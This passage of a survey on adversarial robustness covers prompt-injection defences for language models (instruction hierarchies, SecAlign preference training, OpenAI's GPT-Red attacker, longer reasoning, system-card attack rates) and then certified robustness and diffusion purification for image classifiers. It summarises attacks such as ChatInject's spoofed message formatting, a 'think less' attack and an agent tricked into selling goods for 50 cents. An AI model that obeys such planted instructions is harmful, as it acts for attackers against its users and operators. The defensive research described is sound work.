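Models need different training to resist prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself and wrong to follow only because of who gave it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system on which every program runs with full privileges. Conventional computing fixed that problem with levels of access, and fixed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by never treating the form's contents as privileged commands. The paper proposes training similar levels into the model. The developer's system message ranks above the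 user's messages, which rank above text from tools and web pages, and the model follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

To teach this, developers generate conversations that contain a conflict. For example, a system message might restrict a chatbot to cooking, while a web page it reads contains an order to advertise a casino. Developers train the model to reply as it would have if the page had contained no order. The first version had three levels, and its developers trained GPT-3.5 on it with example replies and then with reinforcement learning. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and makes the loss larger for more severe violations, such as a tool's output overriding the platform's safety rules. Moving from three levels to five raises the number of pairings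 that can conflict from three to ten, and no earlier published recipe had been tested on every pairing.

Researchers at Berkeley and Meta have concentrated on the line between instructions and data. In their first method, StruQ (short for structured queries), software puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separately marked fields and deletes any imitation of the markers from the data. The model then trains on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct reply ignores it. *SecAlign* (2024) moved to preference training, which gives the model one reply to favour and one to avoid. The Meta-SecAlign recipe builds these pairs automatically:

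1. Take an instruction with its data, such as a request to summarise a hotel review.
2. Take a second, unrelated example, such as a request to translate a recipe.
3. Insert the second request at a random position in the review, using one of several known styles of attack.
4. Have the original model summarise the clean review. This is the reply to favour, y₊.
5. Have the original model do the translation by itself. This is the reply to avoid, y₋.
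6. Train the model on the altered review with the loss below.

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is the full prompt with the planted request, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π₀ is the corresponding probability for the frozen original, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The loss falls as the probability of the summary relative to the translation increases compared with the original model.

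Inserting the attack at a random position keeps the model from just learning to ignore the end of a document. Because both replies come from the original model, training is less likely to change anything else, such as style or length. But the attacks in step 3 come from a fixed list, and the recipe doesn't search for the insertion that the current model handles worst.

All these methods also depend on each piece of text carrying the right label, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues. The software around a model assigns the labels and can get them wrong. In an attack called ChatInject, text from a tool imitates the formatting of a higher-ranking message. Training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give such messages more influence. Ordinary training data probably strengthen this effect, since they consist largely of conversations in which the model obeys the system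 message.

### Putting the attacker back into training

Another language model might find good attacks on text where gradients can't. OpenAI found that early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore rewarded an attacker both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts.

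OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version, which trains the attacker and a group of defending models together:

1. Choose a scenario, such as an agent reading email, and specify which part of it the attacker controls and what counts as a success.
2. Let the attacker send an injection, observe the response and try again.
3. Reward the attacker for causing a real failure.
4. Reward the defenders for resisting and for still finishing their original task.
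5. Repeat. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks to earn its reward.

This restores the inner maximization, with a trained attacker in place of PGD. The attacker, GPT-Red, could eventually break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

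GPT-Red also does well in scenarios it never trained on. OpenAI recreated a public prompt-injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan and described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

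That makes GPT-Red a far better approximation of the worst case than a list of old jailbreaks. But as with PGD, the model learns to resist the attacks that this attacker can find, and may not resist others. Most developers also couldn't train such an attacker, because OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for some of its largest post-training runs.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

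Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning alone makes a model harder to manipulate. They varied only the amount of reasoning and the strength of the attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini with no adversarial training for the tasks.

The researchers' cleanest experiments used arithmetic. They told the model to ignore any text between two markers and let the attacker write that text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. At any fixed strength of many-shot attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, though it sometimes rose first, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't work out the answer the attacker wants. More reasoning also helped against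 an AI attacker that could adjust its approach over up to 25 attempts. When the researchers planted instructions in web pages, more reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The highest level of reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts skilled people needed, a useful effect but far weaker than the fall to zero in the arithmetic tests.

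The researchers report several exceptions:

- More reasoning gave little protection when an AI attacker could rewrite harmful requests freely. It usually removed the obvious bad intent and asked for information with both good and bad uses, which the rules might allow the model to give.
- Attacks that optimise the input vectors directly still worked well if the attacker controlled enough of them.
- A "think less" attack got o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, which made it vulnerable again. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

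Zaremba and colleagues say that a model needs to separate instructions from data, have rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules. If they are right, reasoning can't replace hierarchy training, which teaches the model to separate instructions from data.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. Once attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of thought has more places where something harmful can appear. If each step had a 0.1% chance of containing forbidden material, a chain of 1,000 steps would have about a 63% chance of containing some. Anyone running an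 open model can read its reasoning, so this defence suits companies that keep the reasoning hidden.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on the model's training. Extra reasoning helped more when the model was already fairly robust and when the attacked inputs resembled its training data. Model size didn't explain the pattern. Even light fine-tuning on attacked data increased the benefit of extra reasoning. This fits OpenAI's results, since the o1 models had already been through safety training, and it means that reasoning supplements training on attacks.

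### What current models withstand

Developers now publish resistance figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Differences between the tests matter as much as the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives an average per attempt for GPT-Red's indirect injections, which are hidden in material that an agent reads. It also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, which counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the earlier GPT-5.6 figures. *GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for the cheaper GPT-6 models. VentureBeat reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from its February card, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported results for Claude Fable 5 from its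 June card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect | average per attempt | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | average per attempt | 2.87% | Bao |
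| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect | average per attempt | 4.20% | Bao |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards on | Graphical computer use | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
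| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on both the number of attempts and the setting. In OpenAI's own test, one attack in 480 succeeds against GPT-6 Astra. With 15 attempts at each of Gray Swan's scenarios, an attacker succeeds in about one in twelve scenarios, even with safeguards on. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded most of the time. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded every time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

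Progress across models has been uneven. If OpenAI's test stayed the same, GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get, is slightly easier to hijack than GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but application developers can't tell from a ranking how often attacks succeed.

Resistance to jailbreaks has also improved. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Newer models have an advantage because attacker models wrote the fixed sets of jailbreaks described in the system card against earlier GPT models. To check that Astra could also resist attacks it hadn't been trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers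 that adapt over several turns, in a test where one harmful answer in any attempt counts as a failure.

These gains don't automatically carry over to the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card reports that jailbreak resistance had got worse and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes one case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early variant, with the separate screening classifiers switched off, using requests for help with evading biological screening. Unlike earlier models, the variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

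The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness. Without them, every application built on that early variant would have had the same weakness.

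## The case for accepting only defences with a proof

A defence's robust accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call this a cat-and-mouse game and argue that only a proof ends it. Their standard is certified robustness, a proof that no change to a given image within a stated budget can alter the model's answer.

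A certificate of robustness is also easier to refute than a robust accuracy score. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample within a certificate's perturbation budget disproves it. If a defence has a score of 60%, one more adversarial example doesn't disprove that score, because it already allows for failures.

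A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image that a permitted change could make the model misclassify. A sound method may still fail to certify images that are safe, so certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right with a certificate, is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Attacks give only an upper limit. On handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs, a newer model's lower limit exceeds an older model's upper limit. At a budget of 0.3 of the range from black to white, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reaches a certified accuracy of 94.0%, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

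### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds noise to turn any classifier into one with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take an ordinary classifier f and an image x with colour values between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when random noise η covers the image:

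g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c )

The noise is Gaussian, independent for every colour value, with standard deviation σ.

An attacker who moves x a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so the share of copies in each class can't change much. Suppose f puts a share p of the copies in class A. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary around class A, at right angles to the attacker's move, because the move then carries as many copies as possible out of the class. Even in that case, after a change δ of L2 length ‖δ‖, the share in class A is still

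Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Class A keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, which means for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This simplified radius assumes that all the other copies fall into one rival class. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up class's share of the copies.

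Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, often 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many fall in class A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the true share, usually at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain.
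5. Otherwise return class A, with the radius R computed from the bound.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would give too high an estimate for a class that won the first round partly by luck. The certificate is also only statistical, so at 99.9% confidence the bound may be too high in up to one run in a thousand.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of 100,000 copies fall in class A, which gives a lower bound of 0.99 on the probability of class A. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 91% of the copies still fall in class A. If the attacker moves it by 1, at least 63% do. The guarantee ends at a distance of 1.16.

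The number of samples limits the radius, however robust the classifier is. If the true share were p, the chance that all 100,000 copies agreed would be p^100,000. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Its Φ⁻¹ is about 3.8, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ, which is 1.9 in this example. With the 10,000 samples that Jung and Szyller use, the limit is 3.2σ, so ten times as much computation raises it by only 0.6σ.

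These are L2 distances, and they become much smaller when converted to L-infinity. An attacker who can change each of n colour values by up to r can move the image a straight-line (L2) distance of up to r√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is 388, and a radius of 1.16 guarantees only 1.16/388 = 0.0030 per value, or about 0.76/255. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1. To certify that radius, σ would have to be at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 copies received the same label. Noise at that level has a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white and leaves little of the picture to classify.

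### Putting a denoiser in front

Smoothing works with a network f of any size, because the theorem makes no assumptions about f. But f has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an older smoothing method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Certified accuracy was 12.8% with an ordinary network and 60.4% with one trained on noisy images.

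In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed leaving the classifier as it is and removing the noise first. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022 with an off-the-shelf diffusion model:

1. Add the Gaussian noise that smoothing requires.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion process with the same amount of noise, and run the model once from there to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.
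4. Repeat for every noisy copy, and compute the radius as before.

The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem applies unchanged. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 without training anything.

Diffusion-based certification requires running a large diffusion model on every noisy copy of the input. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion pipelines, though those pipelines still certify more ImageNet images. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear copy of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Hong and colleagues keep the same amount of sampling but give each colour value its own noise level, adding less noise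 to the pixels that matter most. They report large gains at large radii, but the distance guaranteed in every direction still depends on the smallest noise level.

### Bounding every neuron

Smoothing certifies a noisy version of a classifier. Other methods certify the network itself by calculating the values its neurons can take when the input varies within the perturbation budget.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of them. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

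h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

m = h₂ − h₁

Here m is the lead of the correct class over the other class, so the answer is right when m is positive. Both inputs are 0.5, which gives m = 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ is at most 0.2, and h₂ is at least 0.3. Therefore m is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Because this bound is positive, it is a certificate that no attack within the budget can change the answer.

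With a budget of 0.2, each input lies between 0.3 and 0.7. h₁ can reach 0.4 and h₂ can fall to 0.1, so IBP gives a lower limit of −0.3 and no certificate. But these extremes can't occur together, because h₂ is 0.1 only when both inputs are 0.3, and h₁ is 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7. IBP doesn't account for this because it keeps only a range for each neuron.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces the bend in h₁ with a straight line that lies above it throughout the range, h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. Substituting this into m gives

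m ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.7

which is at least −0.1 when both inputs are at least 0.3. That is closer, but still not a proof.

Branch-and-bound search then splits the problem into two cases at the bend. If x₁ is at most x₂, h₁ is zero and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is greater than x₂, m = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. The lead m is positive in both cases, so the network is safe at this budget.

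Given enough time, such a search, which researchers call complete verification, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. It can be slow because the number of cases grows quickly. Fifty neurons that can each fall on either side of their bend give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good bounds let the search discard most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

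### Training networks that are easy to verify

Researchers therefore train networks whose bounds stay tight. Where adversarial training relies on PGD, which can underestimate the worst loss, certified training minimises a loss computed from the bounds, which may be higher than the true one but is never lower. A popular method, MTL-IBP, mixes the two:

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_PGD

A larger α usually gives more certificates but lower clean accuracy. SABR, the main alternative, runs PGD first, then propagates only a small box around the point PGD found.

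Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, automatically tuned the settings of four such methods, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the newer methods were clearly better than plain IBP. At 8/255, they had made only marginal progress since IBP training began, and plain IBP was still among the best choices for higher clean accuracy.

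Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by the score on the test images. When the team chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse in every comparison. This doesn't invalidate any individual certificate, but accuracy on new images would probably be lower than the published figures.

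### The 2026 verification contest

Since 2020, an annual contest has compared programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's contest, which had 13 programs and 3,373 questions in its main track. Programs earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

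The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the lines in those relaxations to tighten the bounds. It answered 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A deliberately simple entry that used PGD and linear relaxations without branching found 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branching may not explain the whole gap between its proof count and α,β-CROWN's.

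The size of network that these programs can handle depends heavily on the question:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Share that α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety rules over whole ranges of sensor readings | 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 100% of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to every pixel | 80% |
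| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 | 61.5% |
| Seven-layer networks with certified training | not given | Questions chosen for difficulty | 63.3% of 60 |

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to prove robust because their layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The transformers in the contest are about a millionth the size of a large language model. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, although it came tenth overall. The team that set the questions left out images with known attacks and warns that the questions may not expose false proofs, so ACT's result needs checking.

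Verifiers are software and have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or without a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round at every step, so a network very close to a tie between two classes can give a different answer on different hardware. The organisers now use a fixed software setup to check counterexamples, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove the rounding problem. They want future entrants to supply proofs that another program can check.

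### Networks with a limited slope

A network can also have its guarantee built in. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class's score exceeds another class's score by f(x), and this margin has Lipschitz constant K, no input change smaller than the radius f(x)/K can close the gap. For example, a margin of 0.6 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.6. The certificate is the smallest radius over all the other classes. Computing it takes one run of the network and no sampling, so it has no statistical error.

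The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, which can easily become very large. Thirty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a limit of about 190,000, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of their constants is also 1.

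Until recently, most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one and two billion. Earlier methods trained unrestricted matrices and converted them into orthogonal ones, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to the next, with a few extra multiplications per update and a correction after each epoch to remove rounding errors. Assuming that pixels leaving one edge of the picture return at the other, Hu and colleagues also proved that a convolution on a single channel, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. They therefore used shifts instead of convolutions.

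Making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at an L2 radius of 1. Adding depth beyond 32 layers helped very little.

### The best certified accuracies

The table gives leading results from 2026, with one older network that still holds a record.

| Dataset | Distance and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
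|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet (2022) | 54.8% | 40.4% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
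| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports higher figures at larger radii for another method, HyCAS: 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. But some of the HyCAS certificates on CIFAR-10 have a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, which is eight times σ. Ordinary smoothing can't go beyond 3.8σ with 100,000 samples, so these certificates must rest on a different theorem. The HyCAS results should be checked independently before anyone treats them as records.

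At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is SortNet's 40.4%, while the best adversarially trained network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.7% under AutoAttack. As supporters of proofs can point out, the 73.7% can only fall as attacks improve and the 40.4% can only rise, but AutoAttack would have to be missing a great many successful attacks for SortNet to be the safer network. SortNet also misclassifies 45% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 6% for the other network, and for most uses a guarantee would not be worth that many ordinary mistakes.

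The guarantees on large images also cover only very small changes. With an L2 radius of 36/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, an attacker who changes every colour value equally can change each by less than a tenth of one step out of 255.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes specified in its proof. A proof for small L2 changes gives no guarantee against a sticker or a rotated picture. Some proofs cover other kinds of change, but often only tiny ones. In a VNN-COMP test with indoor robots, verification programs certified classifiers against camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

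Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. An unrestricted attacker can also make small changes, so a model that fails under them isn't safe against stronger attackers either. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", whereas a proof can work with a distance. This is a good reason to want the certificates, but not to accept only defences that have them, since a real attacker may have easier options than a small change.

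A certified answer can also be wrong, because a certificate shows only that all nearby images get the same answer. An attacker who changes an image by more than the certified radius can even reach one whose wrong answer is certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users may read too much into the word "guaranteed", and that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes.

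Certificates are still useful in a running system. If the system certifies an incoming image to a radius of 1, and an attacker changed it by less than 1, the original image would have received the same answer. The system can therefore abstain whenever the radius is too small. An attacker can, however, try to make it abstain, which may be harmless for a photo archive but dangerous for a car.

Computation time is a more practical objection. Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network for each image, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images. Complete verification can take even longer. Kaulen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with MTL-IBP at 2/255, and verifying them took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which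 settings were best. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify. Lipschitz networks already are, since their certificates need almost no extra computation, but they are less accurate.

Text is where the demand for proofs runs into the most trouble, because it has no agreed measure of a small change. The safeNLP questions in VNN-COMP show how researchers try to get around this. They concern two small classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries:

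1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers with an existing language model.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these lists.
5. Try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

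The two best programs settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any real sentence. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers.

safeNLP suggests using such classifiers as filters in front of larger models. A language model behind the filter would still have no certificate of its own, even with proofs about the ordinary software around it.

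## The case for cleaning or screening inputs and outputs

A filter can be useful even without a proof of robustness. Retraining a large model for each new attack takes a lot of computing power and may change how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, so many developers leave the model unchanged and add a separate component. Some components clean each input before the model processes it, which researchers call purification. Others, called guard classifiers, screen inputs or outputs and block those that look dangerous. Such a component can be much smaller than the model it protects. It can also protect a model that somebody else trained, and developers can replace it without changing that model.

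### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

An adversarial change to an image is small and precise, so a little random damage may destroy it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a defence called DiffPure on this idea:

1. Take the incoming image x, which may or may not contain an attack.
2. Add Gaussian noise η to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · η, where a is close to 1 for light noise and falls towards 0 for heavy noise.
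3. Starting from that noise level, run a diffusion model that removes the noise in many small steps.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Certification methods based on denoising add noise to thousands of copies of an input, then clean and classify each one. DiffPure does this with only one copy, so it needs far less computation but gives no proof of robustness.

Nie and colleagues proved that as noise is added to attacked and clean images, their distributions can only become more alike. With enough noise the two are almost the same, so a diffusion model trained on clean images should be able to turn a noisy attacked image into a clean one. But too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, so the noise level has to be a compromise.

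In the first DiffPure results, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. DiffPure's advantage was larger against attacks that weren't used in adversarial training. A network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against those, but only 19.2% against L2 attacks and 4.8% against attacks that slightly warp the picture. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three types of attack.

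### How much of the protection was real

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker has to compute gradients through the whole process, including every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used a method that approximates the gradients. Each run also adds different random noise, which changes the gradient, so attackers average the gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

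Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, but later attacks used better gradients and more steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) was an early reassessment. In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues computed the full gradients by recalculating intermediate results as needed, and ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise samples per step. Robust accuracy fell to 45.8%, and doubling the number of steps or samples didn't lower it further.

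Testing each attacked image only once can still make a randomised defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker may be able to submit the same image again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *DiffHammer*. For example, if each cleaned copy of an attacked image has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier, ten submissions have a 65% chance of at least one success. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found and corrected errors in earlier gradient code in *DiffBreak*, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten cleaned copies fooled the classifier. They also tested a fairer version of the defence, which takes a majority vote over the ten copies.

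In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) removed all the randomness by using the same noise for the attack and the test.

| Test of DiffPure-style purification, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradients, one cleaned copy | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, one cleaned copy | 45.8% | Li and colleagues |
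| Corrected gradients, majority vote over ten copies | 39.5% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Noise known to the attacker | 23.7% | Liu and Wei |
| Corrected gradients, any of ten copies may fail | 17.2% | Kassis and colleagues |

The classifiers and test images differ somewhat between rows, but not enough to explain such large gaps in the results. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 19.9% for a diffusion purifier at 4/255, compared with 42.2% in an earlier test. The paper's attack took two days on two high-end processors, which helps explain why weak tests of purification have been so common.

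Liu and Wei also found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals, although it is usually explained as moving them back. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose from about 1.1 to about 3.6. The random noise affected the result far more than the attack did. When the researchers fixed the noise, the cleaned versions of neighbouring images were about four times closer together than the images had been before cleaning. This compression gives real protection, because it shrinks the attacker's change along with every other small difference. Against an attacker who knew the noise, robust accuracy was 0.1% with 10 noise steps, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150, but more noise also lowers clean accuracy.

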